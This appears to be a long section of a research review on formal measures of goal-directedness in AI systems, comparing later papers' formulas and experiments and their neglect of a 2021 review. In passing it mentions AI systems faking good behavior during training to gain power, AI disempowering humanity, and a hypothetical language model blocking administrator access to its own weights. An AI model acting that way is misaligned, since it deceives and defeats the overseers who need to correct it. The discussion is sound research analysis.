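The latest entry on the review's list is Dylan Xu's April 2024 post *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (RL is reinforcement learning). It builds on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), which introduced the basic definition a month earlier and isn't on the list. Xu estimated that if transformative AI is built, the chance that AI disempowers humanity this century is roughly 60 percent if AI systems are goal-directed and 30 percent if they are not.

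The measure compares ways of producing a policy. One is to pick an action at random for every state. Another is to give every possible move a random reward and train a policy to collect as much reward as possible. A policy π is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it:

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

In a small example that is not from the post, a system can be in one of two places, A or B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. That gives four policies. Each of the four choices (staying or moving, from A or from B) gets a random reward between −1 and 1, and only the long-run average reward counts.

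| Policy | Chance with random rewards | Chance with random actions | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Go to B and stay there | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Keep moving back and forth | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Stay wherever it starts | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last policy is never the best, because staying in one of the two places always gives more reward than staying in the other, and a patient system would go to the better place. Moving back and forth is best a little less often than settling in A, because the average of two random rewards is rarely very high.

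Nobody can calculate these chances directly for a large environment. Dylan Xu therefore produced many policies by each method, in equal numbers, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from random rewards, Bayes' rule implies that

G(π) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A policy with *p* = 0.9 has a G of 9, while one with *p* = 0.5 has a G of 1, meaning it looks no more goal-directed than chance.

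He added a third method to exclude convoluted goals, which gives rewards to only a few moves or to final states. He used these *sparse* rewards as a substitute for simple goals because a short list is enough to describe them. He could then ask whether a policy looked more like the result of sparse rewards than of dense ones. This addresses the same problem as the first test, but makes strange goals less likely instead of ruling them out.

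The main experiment used Taxi, a simple game in which a driver picks up a passenger and delivers them to the right place. Dylan Xu trained 50 policies with rewards only for final states and 50 with rewards for every move. The classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart, given what he called "the right parameters and enough tries". When he tried the classifiers on new policies, they matched his intuition by rating agents trained on the real game as goal-directed, and the same agents as less goal-directed after he changed 70 to 80 of their actions to make them drive in circles.

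The post also reports that the ratings of agents trained on the real game rose with training up to about 10,000 rounds and then began to fall. If the extra training made the agents better drivers, the fall conflicts with the efficiency half of the review's fifth test. Dylan Xu called the result "a little concerning" and took it as a sign that the classifier might not work on agents with far more training than its examples, which had only 1,000 rounds.

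### What Xu and Rivera took from the review

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), a related paper, cites the review. It extends the measure to other environments and to a language model. Xu and Rivera presented it as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

The paper mentions the review three times, citing it for earlier definitions of goal-directedness, for the idea that goals should be concepts in a system's model of the world, and for the broad meaning of "agency". It doesn't mention the review's five tests or score its own definition on them.

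All five subjects appear in the paper anyway. Xu and Rivera want goals to be simple, treat a system as goal-directed if a goal describes it well, expect it to adapt to new circumstances, and allow for policies that are only nearly optimal. They also expect policies trained with sparse rewards to be far-sighted. They credit several of these ideas to other sources, including Dennett and *Agents and Devices*, so the overlap doesn't show that they took the ideas from the review. They compare their own definition in detail with two other formal definitions, Kosoy's and the one in *Agents and Devices*, which belong to the two approaches that the reviewers had found most promising. The review may have influenced that choice, or there may have been few formal definitions to choose from.

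Mark Xu held that the discount parameter had nothing to do with whether a system is goal-directed, but in Xu and Rivera's measure it can determine whether goal-directedness is detectable. Xu and Rivera gave what they called a loose argument that short-sighted policies will have a low G, and the example with two places supports it. If only the next reward counts, staying and moving are equally likely to be best in each place, so random rewards produce all four policies equally often. The measure then can't distinguish short-sighted systems from random ones, however well they choose.

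The experiments only partly support the measure. In 10,000 small environments with 10 states and 4 actions each, the best clue to whether a policy came from random actions was how often it stayed put, as in the example. Access to many other states suggested that a policy came from rewards, and earlier work by Alex Turner and colleagues had linked the same features to seeking power. But the classifiers could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones in these environments. In environments with less structure, the best policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the measure had little to detect.

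For the language model, Xu and Rivera used Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. They trained one version on math problems with corrections to a single token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and another with corrections to every token. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds of training apart, even when the models had learned from a different set of math problems. Versions with corrections to ten tokens fell in between.

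That is evidence that the sparseness of training feedback leaves a recognizable trace, but not that the trace is goal-directedness. Getting feedback on one token of a math solution doesn't by itself give a model a goal, and the experiment includes no independent sign that the model acquired one. The distinction between sparse and dense feedback interested Xu and Rivera because ordinary language models get feedback on every token during their initial training. They speculated that this might produce a capable system without goals of its own, the possibility Shah had raised in 2019.

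The review may have influenced later work more through personal contact than through links. Hubinger, Ngo and Kokotajlo all commented on drafts of it. Hubinger also supervised Mark Xu, Ngo mentored Koch and Dylan Xu, and Kokotajlo gave feedback on Xu and Rivera's paper. The later authors could have learned of the review, or of its ideas, from these commenters, so the links don't show that it reached many researchers outside this group.

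## Later definitions written without the 2021 review

Few later accounts of goal-directedness visibly draw on the 2021 review. Of seven works published between March 2021 and February 2026, only one cites it, and that work is only half right about what the review claimed.

Two of the seven appeared as posts. Grace wrote hers in March 2021 as a direct reply to Shah. Joe Carlsmith distinguished "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training in order to get power. The other five are academic papers:

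- MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a formula for how well a goal predicts what a system does.
- Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully language models use the abilities they have.
- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, graded AI agents on four scales to help regulators.
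- Rajcic and Søgaard argued in August 2025 that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.
- Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a language model's moves through a maze with its apparent beliefs about the maze.

| Work | Date | Names Shah's posts? | Names the 2021 review? | Tests that reappear |
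|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Mar 2021 | Yes | No | Generalization, efficiency |
| Carlsmith | 2023 | No | No | Explainability, generalization |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 2024 | No | No | What goals are; explainability and competence in part |
| Everitt and colleagues | Apr 2025 | No | Yes | Competence; generalization in part |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Apr 2025 | No | No | Far-sightedness in part; generality and impact as separate scales |
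| Rajcic and Søgaard | Aug 2025 | No | No | What goals are and explainability, both as problems |
| Arghal and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Generalization, competence |

For the two posts, "no" means the text doesn't name the work, though the post could still link to it. The last column is a judgment about resemblance and doesn't show where anyone got an idea.

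### Ability and willingness

Everitt and colleagues mention the review twice. They list it once among approaches that equate goal-directedness with task performance, and once alongside Xu and Rivera's paper among works that fail to separate goal-directedness from capability.

This is fair to only one half of the review's fifth test. The reviewers wrote that a system needs only a minimal ability to accomplish its goal, which makes much the same separation. But they also wanted efficiency to rise with goal-directedness, without allowing for what a system is able to do. A slow chess program would count as less goal-directed than a fast one, even if it can't do any better.

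Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a system's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In simplified notation, their formula is

GD = (A − B) / (C − B).

A is the agent's average result on a task, B is the average result of acting at random, and C is the best average result possible for an agent with the same relevant capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

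One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and the agent can measure them only imprecisely, though it may repeat a measurement as often as it likes. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimeters and a builder who knew every height would average 17.5. Suppose that an agent is poor at measuring, so that the best it could average is 16.5, and that it actually averages 16. (Those two figures are invented.) Then

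GD = (16 − 15) / (16.5 − 15) = 0.67.

Compared with the perfect builder, the same agent would get only 0.4.

To estimate C, the researchers first ask the agent only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then add errors drawn from that record to the true heights in the tower task and simulate stacking the two blocks that now seem tallest. C is the average over 10,000 such simulations.

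The formula fits the reviewers' own vocabulary surprisingly well. They had used *regret*, the gap between a system's result and the best possible one, to distinguish efficiency from ideal accomplishment. If P is the perfect builder's result, the agent's actual regret is P − A, which concerns its efficiency, and the smallest regret within its power is P − C, which concerns its ideal accomplishment. Subtracting the second from the first leaves C − A, the avoidable part, and

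1 − GD = (C − A) / (C − B).

In the example, the agent's regret is 1.5 centimeters, and it could have avoided 0.5 centimeters of that. The reviewers had both quantities but did not subtract one from the other.

The fifth test's requirement of minimal ability also follows from the formula. If an agent can't do better than chance, C equals B and the formula would divide by zero, so the agent gets no score.

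Shimi's 2020 "focus" measure compared a system with what training could have produced, but failed over the question of how much training to count. Comparing the agent with its own abilities avoids that problem but requires deciding what counts as an ability. An agent that measures each block once and starts building may be unwilling to measure again, or may not realize that it would help. Everitt and colleagues assume that their models know how to combine the subtasks. For three of the four main tasks, they had to nudge the models to recognize that a first guess might not be the best.

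They also assume that a short subtask requires less goal-directedness than the whole task. If the agent in the example had been careless in the subtask too, they might have estimated C at 16.2, and the agent's score would have risen from 0.67 to 0.83 even though it built the same towers. An agent that was equally lazy in the subtasks and the whole task could get a perfect score.

This paper hardly discusses what goals are, because the researchers state the goal in the prompt. They don't measure how strongly a model pursues aims it picked up in training, such as finishing quickly, though they note that these could conflict with careful measurement. The Misspecified Goal argument is about such aims, so a high score for following the prompt is weak evidence for or against it.

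### A formula for Dennett's idea

MacDermott and colleagues started from the intentional stance, as the reviewers' favored definition did. On their account, a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that one can predict its choices well by supposing that it is optimizing that function. In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes toward it with probability *p*. They calculate its score as follows:

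1. Choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible otherwise. This gives one prediction for each level of competence.
3. Pick the prediction that fits the mouse best.
4. Measure how much better that prediction does than a coin flip.

For this mouse, the result simplifies to

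MEG = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln (1 − *p*),

where MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. The second step is there so that an imperfect mouse can still count as goal-directed, which is in the spirit of the fifth test.

The paper proves that the measure meets three requirements:

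- Multiplying the utility function by a number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score.
- The score is lowest for random choices and highest for uniquely optimal ones.
- A system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect.

None of these is among the five tests. The first requirement would have ruled out Shimi's March 2021 formula for explainability, which Wentworth criticized on the same grounds. But a researcher could arrive at this requirement without reading a forum thread, since it is standard to treat utility functions that differ only in these ways as equivalent.

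Because the multiplier can be negative, the utility function that rewards cheese gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same high score as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a negative score to anything that does worse than chance.

In a footnote that doesn't mention Shah, the paper addresses his point that every policy maximizes some utility function tailored to it. It lets utility depend on things like the mouse's location but not on the mouse's actions. The missing citation is a minor omission, since Grace had noted that others made the observation before Shah. Excluding actions has a drawback for language models, whose actions are the words they write. The paper concedes that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very informative.

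A reader of the 2021 review would have noticed two other weaknesses in MEG. First, MEG compares a goal-based explanation with random guessing, whereas the explainability test compares it with a mechanical explanation. The mechanical rule "turn toward the cheese" predicts the perfect mouse without error, yet the mouse still gets the full score of 0.69. Second, MEG measures behavior only in the usual circumstances, so Shah's TicTacToe table would score the same as the minimax program until somebody changed the rules. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and suggest that altering the environment might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

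Like the probabilities in *Agents and Devices*, the score also depends on how much there is to observe. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices, each time taking the only optimal option, scores 6.9. That is ten times the score of the mouse with one choice, though the first mouse may not want cheese more strongly. The paper therefore interprets MEG as an amount of evidence.

One of its theorems creates a problem for the fourth test. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as highly for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. This is because an agent that wants a certain result next week acts as if it wanted the state tomorrow that leads to it. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week to find evidence of goal-directedness. But a high score for tomorrow can't show whether the agent cares about anything later, so the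 measure is little help in finding out how far-sighted a system is.

### Whether any measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize this formula, and some of their objections are stronger than others. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They conclude that any agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. But MEG is zero in this case, as the third requirement guarantees. They concede this in a footnote and reply that all behaviors are then equally goal-directed toward the cheese, which is true but doesn't count against the formula, since all of them score zero.

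They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. The mouse again seems to score zero however one draws the causal diagram, although they suggest that the result depends on the diagram. If every route leads to the same utility, the most random way to achieve that utility is to flip a coin at each turn, so the only available prediction is no better than chance.

Their objection about granularity is much better. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. In general, if one goal adds a condition to another, anything that achieves the stricter goal also achieves the looser one. In 2020, Michele Campolo had raised a similar difficulty for Shimi's "focus" measure, using two systems with neighboring targets.

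They draw a general conclusion about measurement from cases like these. Dennett's approach allows several interpretations of a system to be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A score therefore describes how well a modeling framework fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself.

This is a serious problem for the explainability test. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, there is no single fact about how much better goal-based explanations are than mechanical ones. The reviewers had already called "better explained" vague, but even people who agreed on its meaning would have to choose which goals to consider and which facts about the system to predict. One researcher might record only where the mouse ends up, another its whole route, and they could get different scores for the same mouse.

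The argument shows that the scores are relative, which is less damaging than it sounds. A car's speed is relative too, but two people who both measure it against the road will get the same answer. Likewise, researchers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the formula will agree on the score, though they have no compelling reason to choose those variables over others. Rajcic and Søgaard are close to this view. They don't call the existing measures fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to be open about their assumptions and to use the measures only where those assumptions fit.

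Some of the ambiguity also doesn't matter in practice. The paper's example from AI safety is a language model that may be trying to stop people from gaining administrator access to its weights. If every reasonable interpretation of its behavior predicts that it will block them, its operators needn't decide which one is correct. The ambiguity does matter when the interpretations all fit the behavior observed so far but predict different behavior in a new situation, which was Shah's worry about the intentional stance.

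Experiments could answer several of the paper's questions. For instance, moving the cheese could show whether the mouse would still go for it in another maze. The generalization test concerns questions like this, and such experiments can rule out interpretations one at a time, though never all but one. The explainability test can similarly be kept as a relative standard, which a definition could pass only for a stated set of variables and a stated rival explanation.

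Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to simulate many interacting agents and watch for features such as persistence, without ascribing goals to them. This may not avoid the problem, because an observer who calls an agent persistent must have some idea of what it is persisting at.

### Judging an agent by its own beliefs

The efficiency half of the fifth test penalizes the hiker with the outdated map because it doesn't account for a system's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues designed a method for such cases. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes, and trained classifiers to read from its internal activity how it represented the contents of each square. They could then calculate the best move on this decoded map and compare it with the model's actual move.

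If the decoded map shows the exit on the left when it is really on the right, a step to the left is a mistake in the actual maze but correct given the map the model seems to be using. One weakness of the method is that the decoded map is only the researchers' estimate. If the classifier is wrong, the method may count an unjustified move as justified.

Arghal and colleagues also rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped start and finish, which changes the layout but not the difficulty. This is a limited but concrete version of the generalization test, for which the reviewers had offered no measurement. In other mazes they placed a key that opened nothing, to see whether the model would go after something that only looked like a goal. They used the model's internals to decide which behavior would count as goal-directed, so their approach doesn't fit either side of the dispute between behavioral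 and structural definitions.

### The concept in other arguments

Grace, Carlsmith, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel needed the concept for their own arguments and were less concerned with measuring it. Grace marked Shah's sense of "goal-directed" with the subscript "Rohin". She took it to mean, roughly, behaving similarly across situations and gathering resources, rather than twitching in pursuit of one exact history. She was not convinced by this usage, but tentatively favored having as many concepts as possible.

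She granted that any behavior could be coherent in principle. Her reply was that coherence can still make some behavior more likely. In her example, an assistant bot does three things for its owner:

1. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week.
2. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes.
3. It accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening.

The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership whose only extra benefit is useless. If the bot in fact prefers its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, its own preferences give it a reason to change. This is true even though an observer can always invent strange preferences that make its choices coherent. Grace expected the bot's changes to produce a similar but less wasteful bot, which would pursue its goals more forcefully. She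 didn't claim to know how strong the pressure to become coherent is, and observed that it has not made humans coherent.

Under the review's fifth test, the claim that less waste means more goal-directedness would be nearly true by definition. Grace presented it as a plausible hypothesis, which is more informative because someone could disprove it.

Carlsmith called a system's goal-directedness clean if one can separate a "goal slot" from an engine that would work equally well for any goal in the slot. He called it messy if it comes from local habits and impulses that are hard to sort into goals and abilities. He placed humans somewhere in between, because they can plan for new tasks but also reach for a cookie without having decided to.

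In one of his examples, a bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, but the same rules would work poorly in another market. The first trader is more efficient and the second more adaptable, so two of the five tests, competence and generalization, would rank them in opposite orders.

Another example is a problem for Everitt and colleagues' formula, which needs a clear line between ability and willingness. Bob and Fred, who are equally intelligent and fit, apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and loves the work. Carlsmith expects Fred to be better at the job, because pity and disgust would distract Bob however hard he tried. If those feelings limit what Bob *can* do, C is low for him and he may be fully goal-directed.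 If he could overcome them but doesn't, C is high and he is not fully goal-directed. For a messy system, there may be no fact about which description is correct.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used much the same method as the reviewers on an entirely different set of texts. They collected seven definitions of an agent from computer science, dated 1995 to 2024, looked for common elements, and turned these into graded scales for autonomy, efficacy (an agent's impact on its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They report that all seven definitions include goal-directed behavior, which is a stretch because the oldest doesn't mention goals. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat.

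The paper's scale for goal complexity runs from 0, for no goal, to 5, for a system that can generate its own goals without limit. AlphaGo gets a 2 because it has a single goal that takes a complex sequence of actions to achieve. Waymo's self-driving car gets a 4. The paper treats complexity as the sign of a more capable agent, whereas alignment writers usually treated simplicity as the sign of a real goal. These ideas are compatible if a complex goal is one with many subgoals. But the paper also suggests measuring complexity by the length of a goal's shortest description. On that measure, a "goal" that lists every twitch of a robot moving at random would be extremely complex, even though the review's first test was meant to exclude exactly that kind of goal.

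Regulators need to match their oversight to the kind of agent, so separate scales help them more than a single score. Using separate scales is closer to Ngo's advice, which was to treat agency as a cluster of traits and study each one, than to the definition the reviewers were looking for.

### Why so few authors used the review

A missing citation does not prove that the authors were unaware of the review. The Everitt and colleagues paper cites the review but none of the 2018–19 posts by Shah, one of its co-authors, who must have known about his own posts. Shah had also commented on a draft of the review and summarized it in his newsletter. Tom Everitt co-wrote the earlier MacDermott and colleagues paper, which doesn't cite the review. He may have discovered the review later, or he may have thought it irrelevant to that paper. Carlsmith thanks Evan Hubinger, who also commented on drafts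 of the review, for discussing part of Carlsmith's section. The only direct evidence of limited reading comes from Grace. Her post, published about nine weeks after the review, opens with a warning that she hadn't read everything on the topic, even on LessWrong.

The tests may have gone unused because they are too imprecise to help anyone designing a formula. MacDermott and colleagues could prove that their measure met their own three requirements because those are mathematical statements, but nobody can prove that a score rises with generalization until someone defines generalization. The tests can still exclude a measure, since MEG fails the third test if one takes it literally. Imprecision would explain why the papers that propose formulas did not use the tests, but none of the seven works criticizes the tests or gives a reason for not using them.

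Differences in purpose explain more of these omissions. Grace was writing about what pushes systems toward goals, Carlsmith assumed goal-directedness in order to discuss deception, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were writing for regulators, so none of them had to choose among rival definitions. But MacDermott and colleagues wanted a formal version of Dennett's idea because of the risks from AI. The reviewers had hoped somebody would produce almost exactly that, so a difference in purpose doesn't explain why MacDermott and colleagues didn't mention the review.

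Academic citation habits are one possible explanation. The papers cite one another heavily. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss the three earlier attempts at measurement, including Xu and Rivera's, and Arghal and colleagues cite all three along with Rajcic and Søgaard's critique. By 2025, an author could survey the subject from papers alone. But authors could also cite web pages. Everitt and colleagues cite the review and two other forum posts, and MacDermott and colleagues cite a blog post and a magazine article. Habit helps to explain why authors could overlook the review once there were papers to cite, but it explains much less about 2024, when there were few.

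Shimi's change of method in August 2021 is the least convincing explanation. Grace had already published by then, none of the later works mentions the change, and Everitt and colleagues still cited the review in 2025. The change could plausibly have had an indirect effect if it meant that nobody turned the tests into a paper that other researchers would come across, but citations can't confirm this.

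Arriving at an idea twice is not always a waste. Shimi in 2021, MacDermott and colleagues, and Everitt and colleagues all corrected their scores for what random behavior would achieve. The two later groups would still have had to prove their theorems and build their simulations even if they had taken the idea from an older post.

The loss is clearer in two cases where the older writing could have changed a paper. Shah and the reviewers had both placed a system's behavior in new circumstances near the center of the concept of goal-directedness, but MacDermott and colleagues left it to future work. Anyone who knows the review only through Everitt and colleagues will believe that it equated goal-directedness with success, although half of its fifth test was meant to distinguish the two.
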